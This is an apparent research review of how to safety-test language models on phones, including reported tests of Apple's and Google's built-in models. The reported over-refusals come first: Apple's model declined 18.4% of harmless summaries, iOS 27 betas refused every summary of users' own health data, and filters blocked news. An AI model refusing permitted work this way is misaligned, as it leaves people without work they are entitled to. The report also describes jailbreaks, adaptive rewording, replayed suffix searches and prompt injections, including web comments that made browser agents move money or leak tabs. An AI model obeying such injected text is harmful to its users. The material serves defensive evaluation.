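Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, used their PowerBench tool to compare five runtimes on the CPUs, GPUs and NPUs of four phones. They didn't test safety, but they found a fault that would invalidate a safety test. Quantized versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini worked normally in llama.cpp on the CPU and GPU. On the NPU, their perplexity rose from about 14 and 11 to over 1,000 because the runtime read memory incorrectly, which means the models could no longer predict ordinary text.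 A judge with only two labels could have scored the resulting gibberish as all safe or all unsafe.

Nexus, the system that Shekar and colleagues used for their phone and server comparison, is the closest to what a safety tester needs. The phone checks a server for jobs at short intervals. Each job specifies a model, a list of prompts and any settings, such as the context limit. The phone downloads the model, verifies the file, runs the prompts and sends back the answers with their timings and the battery's temperature. Nexus can also mark an answer right or wrong by looking for an expected word or pattern. Using this to detect refusals would amount to phrase matching, so a safety tester should ignore those marks and judge the returned answers instead.

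| Tool | How it works | What it measures on the phone | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAIBench | iPhone app and separate desktop program | Speed, memory, processor use, battery | Six kinds, on a desktop only |
| PalmBench | Computer controls phones over USB | Speed, memory, power, temperature | Toxicity and made-up answers |
| LM-Meter | Timers inside the runtime | Time spent in each stage | None |
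| PowerBench | Energy counters inside five runtimes | Speed and energy of each processor | None |
| Nexus | Phone fetches jobs from a server | Answers, speed, battery temperature | None |

### A protocol

A tester can combine these tools' methods with the precautions from research on jailbreaks and quantization:

1. Fix the model file and record its SHA-256 hash, a 64-character fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. A built-in model has no accessible file, so record its version and the operating system's build number.
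2. Record the runtime's version and the processor it uses. Put about twenty ordinary questions to the model on that processor and read the answers. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed the NPU fault.
3. Choose the harmful requests and a harmless match for each one. JailbreakBench has only 100 such pairs, so a tester who wants 400 has to write harmless matches for requests from other collections.
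4. Apply a fixed set of published attacks from several families, and save the final text of every prompt before the test starts. Put the harmless requests through the same disguises, to find out whether the model can follow the disguise at all.
5. Generate the answers on the phone, one request at a time, starting a new conversation for each. Use the system prompt, template, answer limit and sampling settings of the app in question, and add a greedy run for comparing versions.
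6. Label each answer as refusal, coherent compliance or failure. Have people label a sample without knowing which version of the model wrote each answer.
7. Repeat the test after every update to the model, the runtime, the app or the operating system.

Most mistakes are likely to happen during generation. Some settings that suit a speed test are wrong for a safety test. LM-Meter, for example, ignores the markers that tell the runtime to stop, so that every answer has the same length. In a safety test, this would make the model keep writing after it had finished refusing, and the judge would evaluate text that no user would get.

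Crashes can also bias the result. In *Understanding Large Language Models in Your Pockets*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured seven phones and tablets and found that MLC-LLM often crashed during continuous runs. On one tablet, Llama 2 7B crashed so often with longer prompts that they cut the prompts to 32 tokens. Jailbreaks tend to be long, so excluding prompts that led to a crash would remove a disproportionate number of attacks. The tester should save each answer as soon as the phone finishes it, restart from the next prompt after a crash, and count the crash as a failure.

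Reusing earlier calculations for the start of a prompt, as Ollama does, can save a lot of time. In a test by Shekar and colleagues on four server cores, it cut the wait for the tenth reply in a conversation from 7.7 to 0.85 seconds. But it can change answers, so the tester should turn it on only if the app uses it.

A small repeat test can reveal settings that the tester forgot to control. Shekar and colleagues gave a small vision model the same 40 pictures twice, five days apart, using a newer version of their app the second time, and the model gave the same 40 answers. Those answers were short, so longer ones might not repeat as well. If 40 answers produced with greedy decoding change between two runs on the same phone, the tester should find out why before going on.

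Using a spare phone is also wise. In an early experiment, Shekar and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on a Samsung Galaxy M31s, and the phone never worked again. They have not reproduced the damage, so the model may not have been the cause. Running out of memory is a more ordinary problem. With other apps open, their 8 GB test phone had less than 3 GB free, and Nexus would not load a model that needed about 2.5 GB.

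### Where to score the answers

The simplest design is to generate answers on the phone and score them on a computer. The answers to 800 prompts come to less than a megabyte of text, so they are easy to transfer. Because the scoring doesn't depend on the phone, the tester can use the best judge available, have people check its labels, and score everything again if a better judge appears. The answers leave the phone, but that hardly matters when the prompts come from a public benchmark.

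Scoring on the phone makes sense when the text is private, for example if volunteers let a developer monitor their real conversations and only the totals leave the phone. A small classifier such as Llama Guard 3 1B would have to read each prompt and its answer, which together are about 350 tokens for the prompts considered below. At 65 tokens per second, this takes 5.4 seconds per answer, or about 1.2 hours for 800 answers. The phone can save all the answers, unload the tested model and then load the classifier, so the two models don't have to fit in memory together. None of the five tools scores answers with a classifier on the phone, and it is unclear how accurate such a small classifier would be on answers from heavily quantized models. The classifier would usually be quantized too, so the tester has to check the results from that exact file against human labels.

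In the third design, the phone doesn't write an answer at all. It reads the prompt, and the tester looks up how likely the model is to begin with a refusal. The probability of an opening with several tokens is

P(opening) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

For example, if the model gives "I" a probability of 0.90 and "cannot" a probability of 0.80 after "I", the opening "I cannot" has a probability of 0.72. The tester adds up the probabilities of several refusal openings, none of which is the beginning of another.

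This is much faster, and it can detect damage that doesn't show up in greedy answers. Suppose an update lowers the probability of a refusal opening from 0.95 to 0.70. Greedy decoding would probably produce a refusal both before and after the update, but in an app that samples at a temperature of 1, the share of replies that don't open with a refusal would rise from 5% to 30%. The measurement would also help determine whether quantization mainly flips refusals that the original model made by a narrow margin.

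The next-token probabilities that the test needs already exist inside the runtime. MLC-LLM, for example, calculates them and copies them to the CPU, which takes 0.3 to 0.6 milliseconds on a Pixel 8 Pro, according to the LM-Meter measurements. The tester needs a runtime that lets the app read these probabilities, such as llama.cpp, because AICore returns only text.

The weakness of this method is that a reply's opening does not reliably show whether the reply is harmful. Agnihotri and colleagues found many replies that began agreeably but contained nothing harmful, and some models write out their reasoning before refusing or complying. The list of refusal openings also has the same limitations as phrase matching. Before relying on the probabilities, a tester should compare them with judged answers to a few hundred prompts.

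| Design | Phone time for 800 prompts | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a computer | 2.6 hours | Any judge, and the tester can rescore later | Answers leave the phone |
| Score on the phone | 3.8 hours | Private text stays private | Small judge of unknown accuracy |
| Read the refusal probability | 0.5 hours | Detects weakened refusals before they flip | Ignores the rest of the answer |

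Scoring on a computer is the best choice for most tests. Reading the refusal probability would work well as a quick check after each update, with a full test whenever the probabilities have changed.

### Time, heat and battery

The times in the table come from

seconds per prompt = prompt tokens ÷ reading speed + answer tokens ÷ writing speed

Phones read faster than they write because they can process many prompt tokens at once but must write an answer one token at a time. On Shekar and colleagues' phone, a POCO F6, Qwen3.5-0.8B read 60 to 74 tokens per second and LFM2.5 1.2B wrote about 21. These are two different models, so combining their speeds gives only a rough estimate for a model of about that size. For a 150-token prompt and a 200-token answer, it is

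150 ÷ 65 + 200 ÷ 21 = 2.3 + 9.5 = 11.8 seconds

At that rate, 800 prompts take 2.6 hours, and five sampled answers to each take about 13 hours.

Attacks that disguise the harmful requests make the test longer. If a disguise makes the prompt 600 tokens long, each answer takes 18.7 seconds, so running four attacks on each of the 400 harmful requests adds 8.3 hours. Disguising the harmless requests as well doubles the added time. A tester with limited time could disguise only a quarter of the harmless requests, which should be enough to show whether the model can follow the disguise.

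Newer phones are much faster. On a OnePlus 15's CPU, Cai and colleagues measured Qwen2.5 1.5B processing 300 prompt tokens per second and generating 56, which would cut the time for 800 prompts to 55 minutes. The fastest NPU runtime processed almost 1,500 prompt tokens per second but generated only 23, so the same test would take about twice as long on the NPU. The tester should still use whichever processor the app uses, even if it is slower.

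These times hold only if the phone stays at the same speed, but phones slow down as they get hot. During Shekar and colleagues' 180 questions, the battery warmed from 33 to 43 °C and the writing speed fell from 31.2 to 21.4 tokens per second. Heat was only part of the reason, because the early questions needed one-letter answers, the later ones needed hundreds of tokens, and models write more slowly as the text gets longer. In a better-controlled comparison, the phone ran the same prompts with the same settings twice during a longer experiment, and the speed fell from 26.0 to 15.4 tokens per second. The battery was at about 39 °C the first time and 41 °C the second, so battery temperature seems to be a poor guide to how much the processor has slowed.

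The first drop is 31% and the second 41%. If reading and writing both slow by that much, the 2.6 hours become

2.63 ÷ 0.69 = 3.8 hours, or 2.63 ÷ 0.59 = 4.5 hours

and five samples take 19 to 22 hours. This may be too pessimistic, because the phone was already fairly warm when it wrote 21 tokens per second. But it is safer to plan with the slower speeds, since a phone heats up early in a long test. Xiao and colleagues ran a model 20 times in a row on a Xiaomi 14. The temperature rose from about 34 °C to over 40 °C in the first 500 seconds and levelled off near 42 °C after about 1,000. A safety test that lasts several hours would therefore run hot for all but the first quarter of an hour or so.

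Phones slow down when they are hot, so speed tests let them cool first. Cai and colleagues start each experiment with the battery below 28 °C, in airplane mode and with the screen off. A safety test needs less care, because a hot processor should still get the same results from the same calculations. Heat can matter, though, if the test has a time limit. If a tester compares two versions of a model and stops each answer after 15 seconds, the version that runs last may seem safer because the hot phone writes more slowly and its harmful answers are cut short. It is better to limit the number of tokens. Alternating between the versions every 50 prompts or so also spreads any remaining effect of heat over both.

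A test by Shekar and colleagues shows why alternating settings matters. Giving the phone more processor threads seemed to make it read prompts 11% to 18% faster, but the advantage disappeared when they alternated each setting with the default.

A long test also needs a charger. Xiao and colleagues found that a 4-bit Llama 2 7B used 0.031 mAh for each token it read and 0.042 for each token it wrote on one of their more efficient tablets. For 800 prompts this comes to

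800 × (150 × 0.031 + 200 × 0.042) = 10,440 mAh

or about two full charges of a 5,000 mAh phone battery. A smaller model would use much less.

Running several requests at once would save time. On four server cores, Shekar and colleagues got 1.7 to 1.9 times as much text per second with four simultaneous requests. But phone apps usually handle one request at a time, and grouping requests can change some answers.

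### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a tester gives a model the same 400 harmful requests before and after an update. The new version answers 30 requests that the old one refused, and refuses 12 that the old one answered. Overall, it answers 18 more requests, an increase of 4.5 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether such a change could be chance. It ignores the 358 requests with the same verdict both times and looks only at the 42 flips. If the update had no overall effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

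χ² = (|30 − 12| − 1)² ÷ (30 + 12) = 289 ÷ 42 = 6.9

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.009. A split at least this uneven would therefore happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The standard error is roughly √42 ÷ 400 = 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 1.3 to 7.7 points. The update almost certainly weakened the model's refusals of these requests, but it is unclear whether the effect is trivial or serious.

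Using the same requests for both versions makes the test more sensitive. If the tester used a different set of 400 requests for each version and the success rate rose from 10.0% to 14.5%, the standard error of the increase would be 2.3 percentage points, and its confidence interval would just include zero.

The number of prompts needed to detect a change depends on how many prompts flip:

prompts needed ≈ 7.84 × share that flips ÷ (net change)²

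This gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. With 10.5% of prompts flipping, as in the example, detecting a change of 4.5 points takes about 400 prompts, and detecting a change of 2 points takes about 2,100. At 11.8 seconds per prompt, the larger test would take nearly seven hours for each version, and longer if the phone slows down from heat. The tester can run a trial with 100 prompts to estimate the share that flips.

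Sampling five answers to each of 400 prompts isn't equivalent to testing 2,000 prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. A simple solution is to calculate the share of harmful answers for each prompt and compare the two versions across the 400 prompts. Five samples are also too few to give a precise estimate for any single prompt. If the model refuses all five times, its true chance of complying could still be as high as 45%.

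Testing after every update also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a phone gets twelve updates in a year and none of them affects safety, testing after each one at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²). Before blaming an update, the tester should repeat the comparison with new prompts.

A test in which no attack succeeds does not prove that the success rate is zero. The highest true rate that would still produce no successes in 400 attempts at least 5% of the time is

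1 − 0.05^(1/400) = 0.75%

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts, or ten hours on the POCO F6 at its cooler speed.

Even the 0.75% figure holds only if the judge catches every success. The worst judge Gao tested found only 6% of the harmful answers. With that judge, no reported successes in 400 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of 12.5%. The calculation also treats the prompts as independent, but many benchmark requests are variations on the same few themes.

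The limit also doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps trying. If none of 50 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 5.8%, but Nguyen and colleagues started with that result and got a harmful answer to half of their requests just by generating more answers. They did not repeat the complete experiment to see how much its results vary, so they don't claim that the differences they found are statistically significant.

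### Fixed, adaptive and replayed attacks

A fixed set of attacks can reveal weaknesses, but it can't show that a model has no others. A real attacker may use any attack in the set or invent a new one, so

success rate of the best possible attack ≥ success rate of the best attack in the set

The measured rate is therefore a lower bound, provided the tester has corrected for answers that the judge wrongly labeled harmful. The true rate could be much higher, especially if the developer trained the model on the same published attacks, because such training can fail to protect against other attacks.

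Counting the requests for which at least one attack worked gives a better lower bound on an attacker's success rate than averaging the attacks. If one attack works for 40 of 400 requests and another works for 32 others, the average success rate is 9%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds for 18% of the requests.

Some adaptive attacks, which use the model's replies to improve the next attempt, are practical on a phone. For example, a second model on the connected computer can rewrite a request after each refusal, so the phone only has to generate the replies. With up to 20 attempts at each of 400 requests, this takes at most about 26 hours on the POCO F6, and less if the attempts at each request stop once one succeeds.

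Searching for an optimised suffix on the phone isn't practical. The phone takes 2.3 seconds to read each candidate, so trying 100,000 would take 64 hours for a single request. The strongest searches also calculate backwards through the model to find which changes would help, and phone runtimes generally don't support this calculation.

The tester can instead search on a server and replay the resulting prompts on the phone. The server should use the same model file and template as the phone, if the search software can run that file. If the search succeeds for 120 of 400 requests and 108 of those prompts also work on the phone, the phone's success rate is at least 27%. The tester should also replay the best failed attempt for each of the other 280 requests, because some of these may work on the phone. If six do, the rate rises to 28.5%.

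Continuing the search for a while after its first success should make the prompts less sensitive to rounding differences between the two machines. Saving several successful prompts for each request would also help.

Replaying the same attacks on two versions of a model can give a misleading comparison. If the tester searched for prompts that work on the old version, the new version will probably resist some of them because it is different, even if it is no safer. A fair comparison needs a separate search against each version, with the same number of attempts. For routine tests after each update, a fixed set of prompts is simpler, and the tester can use McNemar's test to analyse the prompts whose results changed between versions.

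The model that judges the answers should not also have been used to search for attacks. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their attacks used Qwen3-30B to write prompts or guide the search, and that the same model helped to score the final answers. This process may favor attacks that produce answers the judge scores as harmful, which would not always help a criminal.

### What a report should state

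Readers can interpret and repeat a phone test if its report states:

- the phone model, its memory and its operating-system build
- the model file's name, format and hash, or a built-in model's version at the start and end of the run, since updates can arrive during a long test
- the runtime's version, the processor, and the precision of the activations and cache
- the system prompt, chat template, context limit, answer limit and sampling settings
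- any filters that were active, and whether the tester could distinguish their blocks from the model's own refusals
- the source and number of the harmful and harmless prompts, with a hash of the prompt file if publishing the prompts would be dangerous
- the attacks, the number of attempts per request, and whether the attacks were fixed, adaptive or replayed from another machine
- the judge, its version, any part it played in developing the attacks, and its precision and recall on a human-labelled sample of these answers
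- the numbers of refusals, coherent compliances and failures for harmful and harmless prompts, with crashes included
- for a comparison of two versions, the number of flips in each direction and a confidence interval for the net change
- the date, the running time and the range of battery temperatures

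## What have tests of Apple's and Google's built-in models found?

Outsiders have tested Apple's built-in model several times but have rarely tested Google's. In June 2025, Apple's model and filters resisted nearly all of a large set of known jailbreaks. That October, security researchers disclosed to Apple an attack that had succeeded 76% of the time. Apple has since changed both the model and the filters, so neither result describes a phone with current software. Nobody outside Google seems to have published a jailbreak or prompt-injection test of Gemini Nano on Android.

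### What outsiders can reach

Testers can read an open model's weights, run it without filters and compare it with a full-precision original, but they normally can't do any of this with Apple's model. As far as RSAC, the organizer of a large annual security conference, could determine in *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, apps can't read the model's weights, and every request and answer passes through Apple's filters. Without the original, outsiders also can't measure how compression to 2 bits affected the model's refusals.

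Apple's toolkit for training adapters, the small add-on weights that specialise a model, used to be a partial exception. It included "model assets that match a specific system model version", which a researcher might have been able to use to study the model. But Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems, according to the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*.

Outsiders know little about Apple's built-in language model or the hundreds of smaller models that its devices use to sort messages, rank contacts and analyse photos. According to *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), the smaller models have received almost no systematic public study, partly because extracting them requires firmware images or a device with its software locks removed.

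A built-in model can also change between tests. Apple's usage terms let the company change any Apple Intelligence feature "at any time without notice", though it did tell developers in February 2026 that version 26.4 would include a new model and that they should test their prompts again. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to record the old model's answers before updating, because the old model is hard to get back afterwards.

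A request to Apple's model can end in three ways: a filter raises an error, the model itself declines, or the app gets an answer. Azish explains in *Fixing guardrailViolation in Foundation Models* that harmless prompts can also trigger the filter error when the model's files or the device's language settings are wrong. A tester who counts every error as a successful defence may therefore include errors caused by a faulty setup.

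### CyCraft's test of a beta version

*A First Look*, by the security company CyCraft, reports tests run in June 2025 on a MacBook Pro with the first beta of macOS 26. The tests used 2,280 jailbreak prompts, 196 injection prompts and 300 attempts to make the model reveal its system prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged the results of the jailbreak and injection tests. For jailbreaks, it used the StrongREJECT rubric, reversed so that 100% is the safest score.

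| Model | Jailbreak score | Injections blocked | Score for keeping the system prompt secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's model with filters | 99.5% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen3, reasoning | 98.6% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 95.7% | 69.5% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.9% | 55.1% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | – | 69.5% | 58.2% |

The 99.5% is an average score, not the share of prompts that failed. The remaining 0.5% could come from about 11 fully harmful answers, or 23 that the judge rated half as harmful.

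Apple's jailbreak score is mostly due to its filters. CyCraft gave full marks whenever a filter raised an error, and the filters stopped most of the attacks before the model had written anything. The score is a fair measure of what a Mac user could extract, but it is weak evidence about the refusals Apple trained into the model. The ranking is also unfair because CyCraft describes no comparable filter around the other models, though DeepSeek-Qwen3 still came within a point of Apple.

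CyCraft reports no harmless control prompts for this test, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. During the iOS 26 betas, developers complained in the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* that the filters rejected mainstream political news and any article about someone dying. Part of the high score may therefore come from excessive blocking.

The jailbreaks were probably also fairly easy. Llama 3.2 3B scored 92.9% here, yet in Wang and colleagues' tests it complied with most of the requests that PAIR had reworded. The two teams used different judges, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

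CyCraft has a commercial interest in showing that models need security testing, but its main finding was favourable to Apple, so the scoring rules are a bigger concern than the company's motives.

The injection result is much less impressive, with 58 of 196 attempts succeeding. Apple's lead over Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1-nano is about two prompts, which is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. CyCraft also uses "prompt injection" to mean a user's attempt to override rules in the developer's system prompt, rather than hostile text in an email or web page. A model that fails this test will probably have trouble with third-party text too, but CyCraft did not measure that.

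CyCraft then tried Apple's advice to developers to write important instructions in capital letters. The share of blocked injections rose from 70.4% to 76.0%, a difference of 11 prompts. CyCraft calls the gain significant, but it is only about 1.25 standard errors if the two sets of answers were independent. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the rules to add the capitals, and may have made them clearer in other ways too. Capital letters are easy for a developer to add, but they aren't a reliable defense.

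In the smallest but most informative part of the study, CyCraft took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and had a second language model keep rewording each one based on the replies from Apple's model. People who read the answers found technical detail that could help an attacker in 13 of the 50 runs (26%), and considered five more answers borderline. The 95% confidence interval for the 26% rate is about 16% to 40%.

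The 26% is not directly comparable with the 99.5%, because people judged these answers by a looser standard. The requests also drifted as the second model reworded them. One request for help with counterfeiting became a request for an academic paper on materials and supply chains, which might not help a counterfeiter much. Still, an attacker who adapts gets further than one who works through a fixed list.

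### RSAC's injection attack

RSAC studied attacks that CyCraft left out, in which the hostile text comes from a third party. The text got past both the model's training and the filters, and made the model drop its task and produce output the attacker chose.

The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 trials, with a confidence interval of about 67% to 83%. For each trial in RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, the researchers randomly selected a task for the app, an innocent paragraph from Wikipedia and an offensive or harmful text for the model to output. Varying the task and the surrounding text makes the result more convincing than a single example would be, since a real attacker often won't know what the app has asked the model to do.

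The trials measured whether the attacker could control the model's output. RSAC warns that an attacker might also have reached health records in a fitness app or family videos in an editing app, but it does not report taking data from any real app. RSAC found no sign that anyone had used the attack.

RSAC estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million people were using vulnerable apps. It counted App Store reviews and assumed that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one. That assumption alone accounts for the tenfold range, so the estimate is little more than a guess. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* repeats the figure without explaining where it comes from.

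RSAC told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025. Apple released protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026, and RSAC published its account in April, after Apple had reviewed the technical part. RSAC gives no success rate for the updated systems, so it is unclear whether Apple blocked only this attack or made the model harder to hijack in general. Version 26.4 also introduced the new model and filters that block harmless content less often, so even a retest would not show which change was responsible for any difference in results.

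### Why a 99.5% score and a 76% success rate are compatible

CyCraft averaged its results over thousands of known prompts, most of which were bound to fail against filters that recognise harmful requests, whereas RSAC reported the success rate of one attack that it had designed to work. Suppose that 2,269 of 2,280 jailbreaks always fail and 11 always work. The average score would be 99.5%, but an attacker who finds one of the 11 can keep using it.

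The two attacks also differed in what the filters could detect. A jailbreak usually contains a harmful request or produces a harmful answer, but an injected instruction to recommend a certain website or leave a warning out of a summary may contain nothing harmful for a filter to recognise. CyCraft's own figures fit this explanation, because the same filters stopped nearly all its jailbreaks but let through 30% of its injections.

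RSAC's result matters more for most phone owners, because they are far more likely to receive a hostile email than to jailbreak their own phone.

### Confident errors and refused summaries

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, the August 2026 audit of Apple's model, examined whether a user could tell when the model was wrong, and used no attacks.

The auditors first asked the model 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist. Apple's model answered 69.1% of them with a self-rated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Gemma 3 4B did so for 26.4%, Llama 3.2 3B for 12.7% and Ministral 3B for 7.3%. On ordinary factual questions, Apple's model gave confident wrong answers 67.9% of the time, close to Gemma's 66.0%.

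These errors were hard to spot. The auditors collected 3,019 confident answers, of which 2,161 were wrong. They then trained a classifier to find the errors from 15 things a user can see, such as an answer's length and how much it hedges. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.50, and the classifier reached 0.55. The auditors describe the errors as less detectable than those of any rival, but their own figure for Gemma is slightly lower, at 0.54.

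If a model readily accepts false premises, an attacker might not need a jailbreak or an injection. A false statement in a message could be enough to mislead the model and then its user, though the audit did not test this.

The auditors found a partial remedy that needs no access to the model's weights. The app asks the model the same question five times and withholds the answer if the replies disagree. On 76 false-premise questions, confident false answers fell from 57 to 2. On 103 factual questions, wrong answers fell from 59 to 5, but correct ones also fell from 44 to 24, so the app answered only 29 questions. Generating five replies also takes up to five times as much computation, a heavy load for a phone battery.

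The model also refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts (18.4%), including emails and news, while the three rivals refused none. The summaries it did write were more faithful to the source text than those of the three rivals. Like CyCraft's ranking, the test compares a model with filters to models served in a different way, so it can't show whether the refusals came from Apple's model or its filters.

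To rule out a wrong setting, the auditors switched to Apple's more permissive filter mode, and only one of 304 results changed. But this may not have been a real test, because the auditors say they generally used guided generation, in which the app makes the model fill in a fixed structure. A developer in the forum thread *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* reports that, according to Apple's documentation, the permissive mode works only for plain text and guided generation keeps the default filters. If the summaries used guided generation, the switch had no effect, and the filters could have caused every refusal.

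The auditors did not record which version of the operating system they used, so their results could apply to either the model from before the 26.4 update or the one that replaced it. Nobody repeating the audit can be sure of using the same version.

### New refusals in iOS 27

Apple released new models in June 2026 with the test versions of iOS 27, and some apps stopped working. In the forum thread *Foundation Models*, the developer of a health app reports that the model in iOS 27 beta 2 refused every request to summarise a user's own glucose and menstrual-cycle data. The same code and prompts had worked on the same device under iOS 26. The error came from the model, not from a filter, and the permissive mode did not help. Two features of the app failed in the same way.

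A reply from a second developer describes similar trouble with a journaling app, which still worked on devices with iOS 26. The reply deserves less weight because it opens with "You could reply with:", which suggests that a chatbot drafted it.

In August, the developer of a snooker app found that the filters also blocked the harmless question "Tell me about Judd Trump", presumably because the player shares a surname with the US president. The model answered normally with plain text and the permissive mode, but not with guided generation.

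These are anecdotes about test versions, and they don't give a refusal rate. Apple may also have fixed the problems before the final release. But the health app is a fairly good comparison because only the operating system changed, and the app went from working reliably to failing every time. A developer who had tested it under iOS 26 and trusted the result would have shipped a broken feature.

Developers complain on forums when a model refuses something harmless, but few would notice or report that it had started to answer a harmful request. The new refusals could be a side effect of better protection against attacks, or the model could have become more cautious about medical words without becoming safer in other ways. To find out which, someone would have to test both versions with harmful and harmless prompts. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the 26.4 model or for either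 of the models in iOS 27.

In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple says it assessed its models and each feature for safety before release, and lists prompt injection among the risks. Those internal tests can't replace outside ones. The August audit points out that some of Apple's published results are for versions specialised for one task, which other developers can't use in their apps.

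### What is known about Gemini Nano

Google has published little about how well Gemini Nano's safety training and filters work. It tells Android developers to check their prompts with each version of Nano and assess their own app's risks, but gives them no refusal rates or attack success rates to start from.

Google does publish such tests for its cloud models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes automated attacks that use a hostile email to try to make Gemini send a user's secrets to the attacker. Gemini 2.0 resisted some of these attacks better than Gemini 1.5, but its greater ability also made it more vulnerable to attacks written in natural language, much as more capable small models were easier to fool with elaborate jailbreaks. These results don't show how Nano, which is much smaller, would perform.

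Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, examined public documents about AICore, Apple's framework and two other systems, but ran no tests on devices. They rated each system on matters such as what it keeps and who is accountable when it changes. They rated accountability "undetermined" for both AICore and Apple's framework because they could not settle it from the documents. Both researchers work for Google, which makes the finding about AICore more credible.

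The closest evidence for Nano 4 comes from Deniz and colleagues, who measured low jailbreak resistance in the small open Gemma 4 models it is based on. An independent test on a phone with Nano 4 would show how much Google's further training and AICore's filters help.

A little more evidence comes from computers, where Google's Chrome browser includes a version of Gemini Nano. Since May 2026, any web page or browser extension has been able to send it prompts. Mint Security's *Beware of the tiny agents in your browser* describes two small agents the security firm built on this model. Each read every page the user opened and could fill in forms, click buttons and send data. In staged tests, a comment under a news article made one agent transfer money from a bank page open in another tab. A different comment made an agent send the contents of the user's other tabs to an outside server.

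Mint Security reports that one variant of the attack failed in all five attempts, while others succeeded in all five. Five attempts are too few for a precise success rate. The firm says it found no flaw in Chrome and attacked only its own agents, which had broad powers and didn't ask the user for confirmation. The tests show that Nano can follow instructions hidden in a page, but not how often it would do so in a more carefully designed app.

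*Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) showed that an intruder who already controls a computer can use Chrome's copy of Nano to search the owner's files without any provider monitoring the activity. This attack misuses a working model and is not evidence of how well the model resists jailbreaks.

### What AISeal protects

In October 2026, Google announced AISeal, an isolated virtual machine for Android that holds the personal data an assistant uses, such as an index of emails and calendar entries (Ang and Jiang, 2026, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*). Google designed it to keep that data secret even if an attacker takes over the rest of the operating system. Running the language model itself inside AISeal depends on future work with AICore.

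AISeal addresses a threat other than prompt injection. A hostile email would enter the protected area as ordinary personal data, and the assistant would read it there. Isolation doesn't help the model recognise which sentences are instructions from the user. Google plans strict controls that let only the final answer out, which could stop a hijacked assistant from quietly sending data elsewhere. The answer could still be wrong, or contain something the attacker wanted the user to see.

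### Testing without the weights

Outsiders can learn a lot about a built-in model just by sending it prompts. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's model on 70,000 ambiguous sentences about people at work. In 77% of cases, the model's summary assigned a pronoun to a particular profession, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. A jailbreak test needs far fewer prompts. Since March 2026, Apple has also offered a software kit for calling the model from Python, which makes such tests easier to automate on a Mac.

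Chrome's version of Nano should be easy to test as well, because websites can run it with no consent prompt and no rate limit, a risk to users that TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* warns about. Results from Chrome may not apply to Android, where the version of Nano and the filters may differ.

It is less clear whether Apple's terms permit safety tests. They allow Apple to restrict "automated" use that it considers unreasonable. The notice for its command-line tool forbids programmatic use of its models "except as expressly permitted", according to a developer's question in *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?* If Apple wants outsiders to find weaknesses before criminals do, it could expressly permit safety tests.

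To tell whether a filter or the model itself blocked a prompt, a tester can send each prompt to Apple's model twice as plain text, once with the default filters and once in permissive mode. If only the default run ends in a filter error, the filter was probably responsible. If the model declines both times, that is evidence of a trained refusal. Permissive mode doesn't remove every check, so some cases will remain unclear. Mixing in ordinary questions, such as how to make tea, would catch a faulty setup, because those shouldn't raise errors.

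To compare versions, a tester needs a second device that stays on the old system, like the one the journaling app's developer had. The tester has to set it aside before the update arrives.

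## Can a filter on the phone make up for a weak model?

A small filter can stop most plainly harmful requests before they reach a weakly trained model, and it runs in a fraction of a second on an ordinary phone. For such requests, it can make a weak model roughly as safe as a well-trained one. It is much less clear how well a filter works against someone who studies how to get around it, and the phone's owner can often remove it.

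### LiteLMGuard, a filter tested on phones

*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter of the same name to an Android chat app, between the user and the language model. The filter is a version of ELECTRA, a text classifier with 15 million weights. It labels each prompt as answerable or not, and the app passes only the answerable ones to the language model. The filter works the same way with any language model, so it isn't affected if the model's own ability to refuse is damaged.

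The team used GPT-4o to generate the training examples. For each of 61 kinds of harm, they asked it for 20 prompts that it could answer and 20 that it could not, for a total of 2,440.

The app ran seven models with 1.9 to 3.8 billion weights: Gemma 2B, Gemma 2 2B, Phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini, Llama 3.2 3B, RedPajama 3B and InternLM 2.5. The harmful requests were 50 from AdvBench and 120 from Behaviors, a set that draws on earlier papers and competitions. The team tried each request plainly and under two jailbreaks: DeepInception's nested stories, and AutoDAN, which evolves a natural-sounding disguise over many rounds of selection. They used two measures:

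unsafe response rate = (1 − safe responses ÷ all responses) × 100

relative effectiveness = (1 − unsafe rate with the filter ÷ unsafe rate without it) × 100

If the filter lowers a model's unsafe response rate from 80% to 10%, for example, its relative effectiveness is 87.5%.

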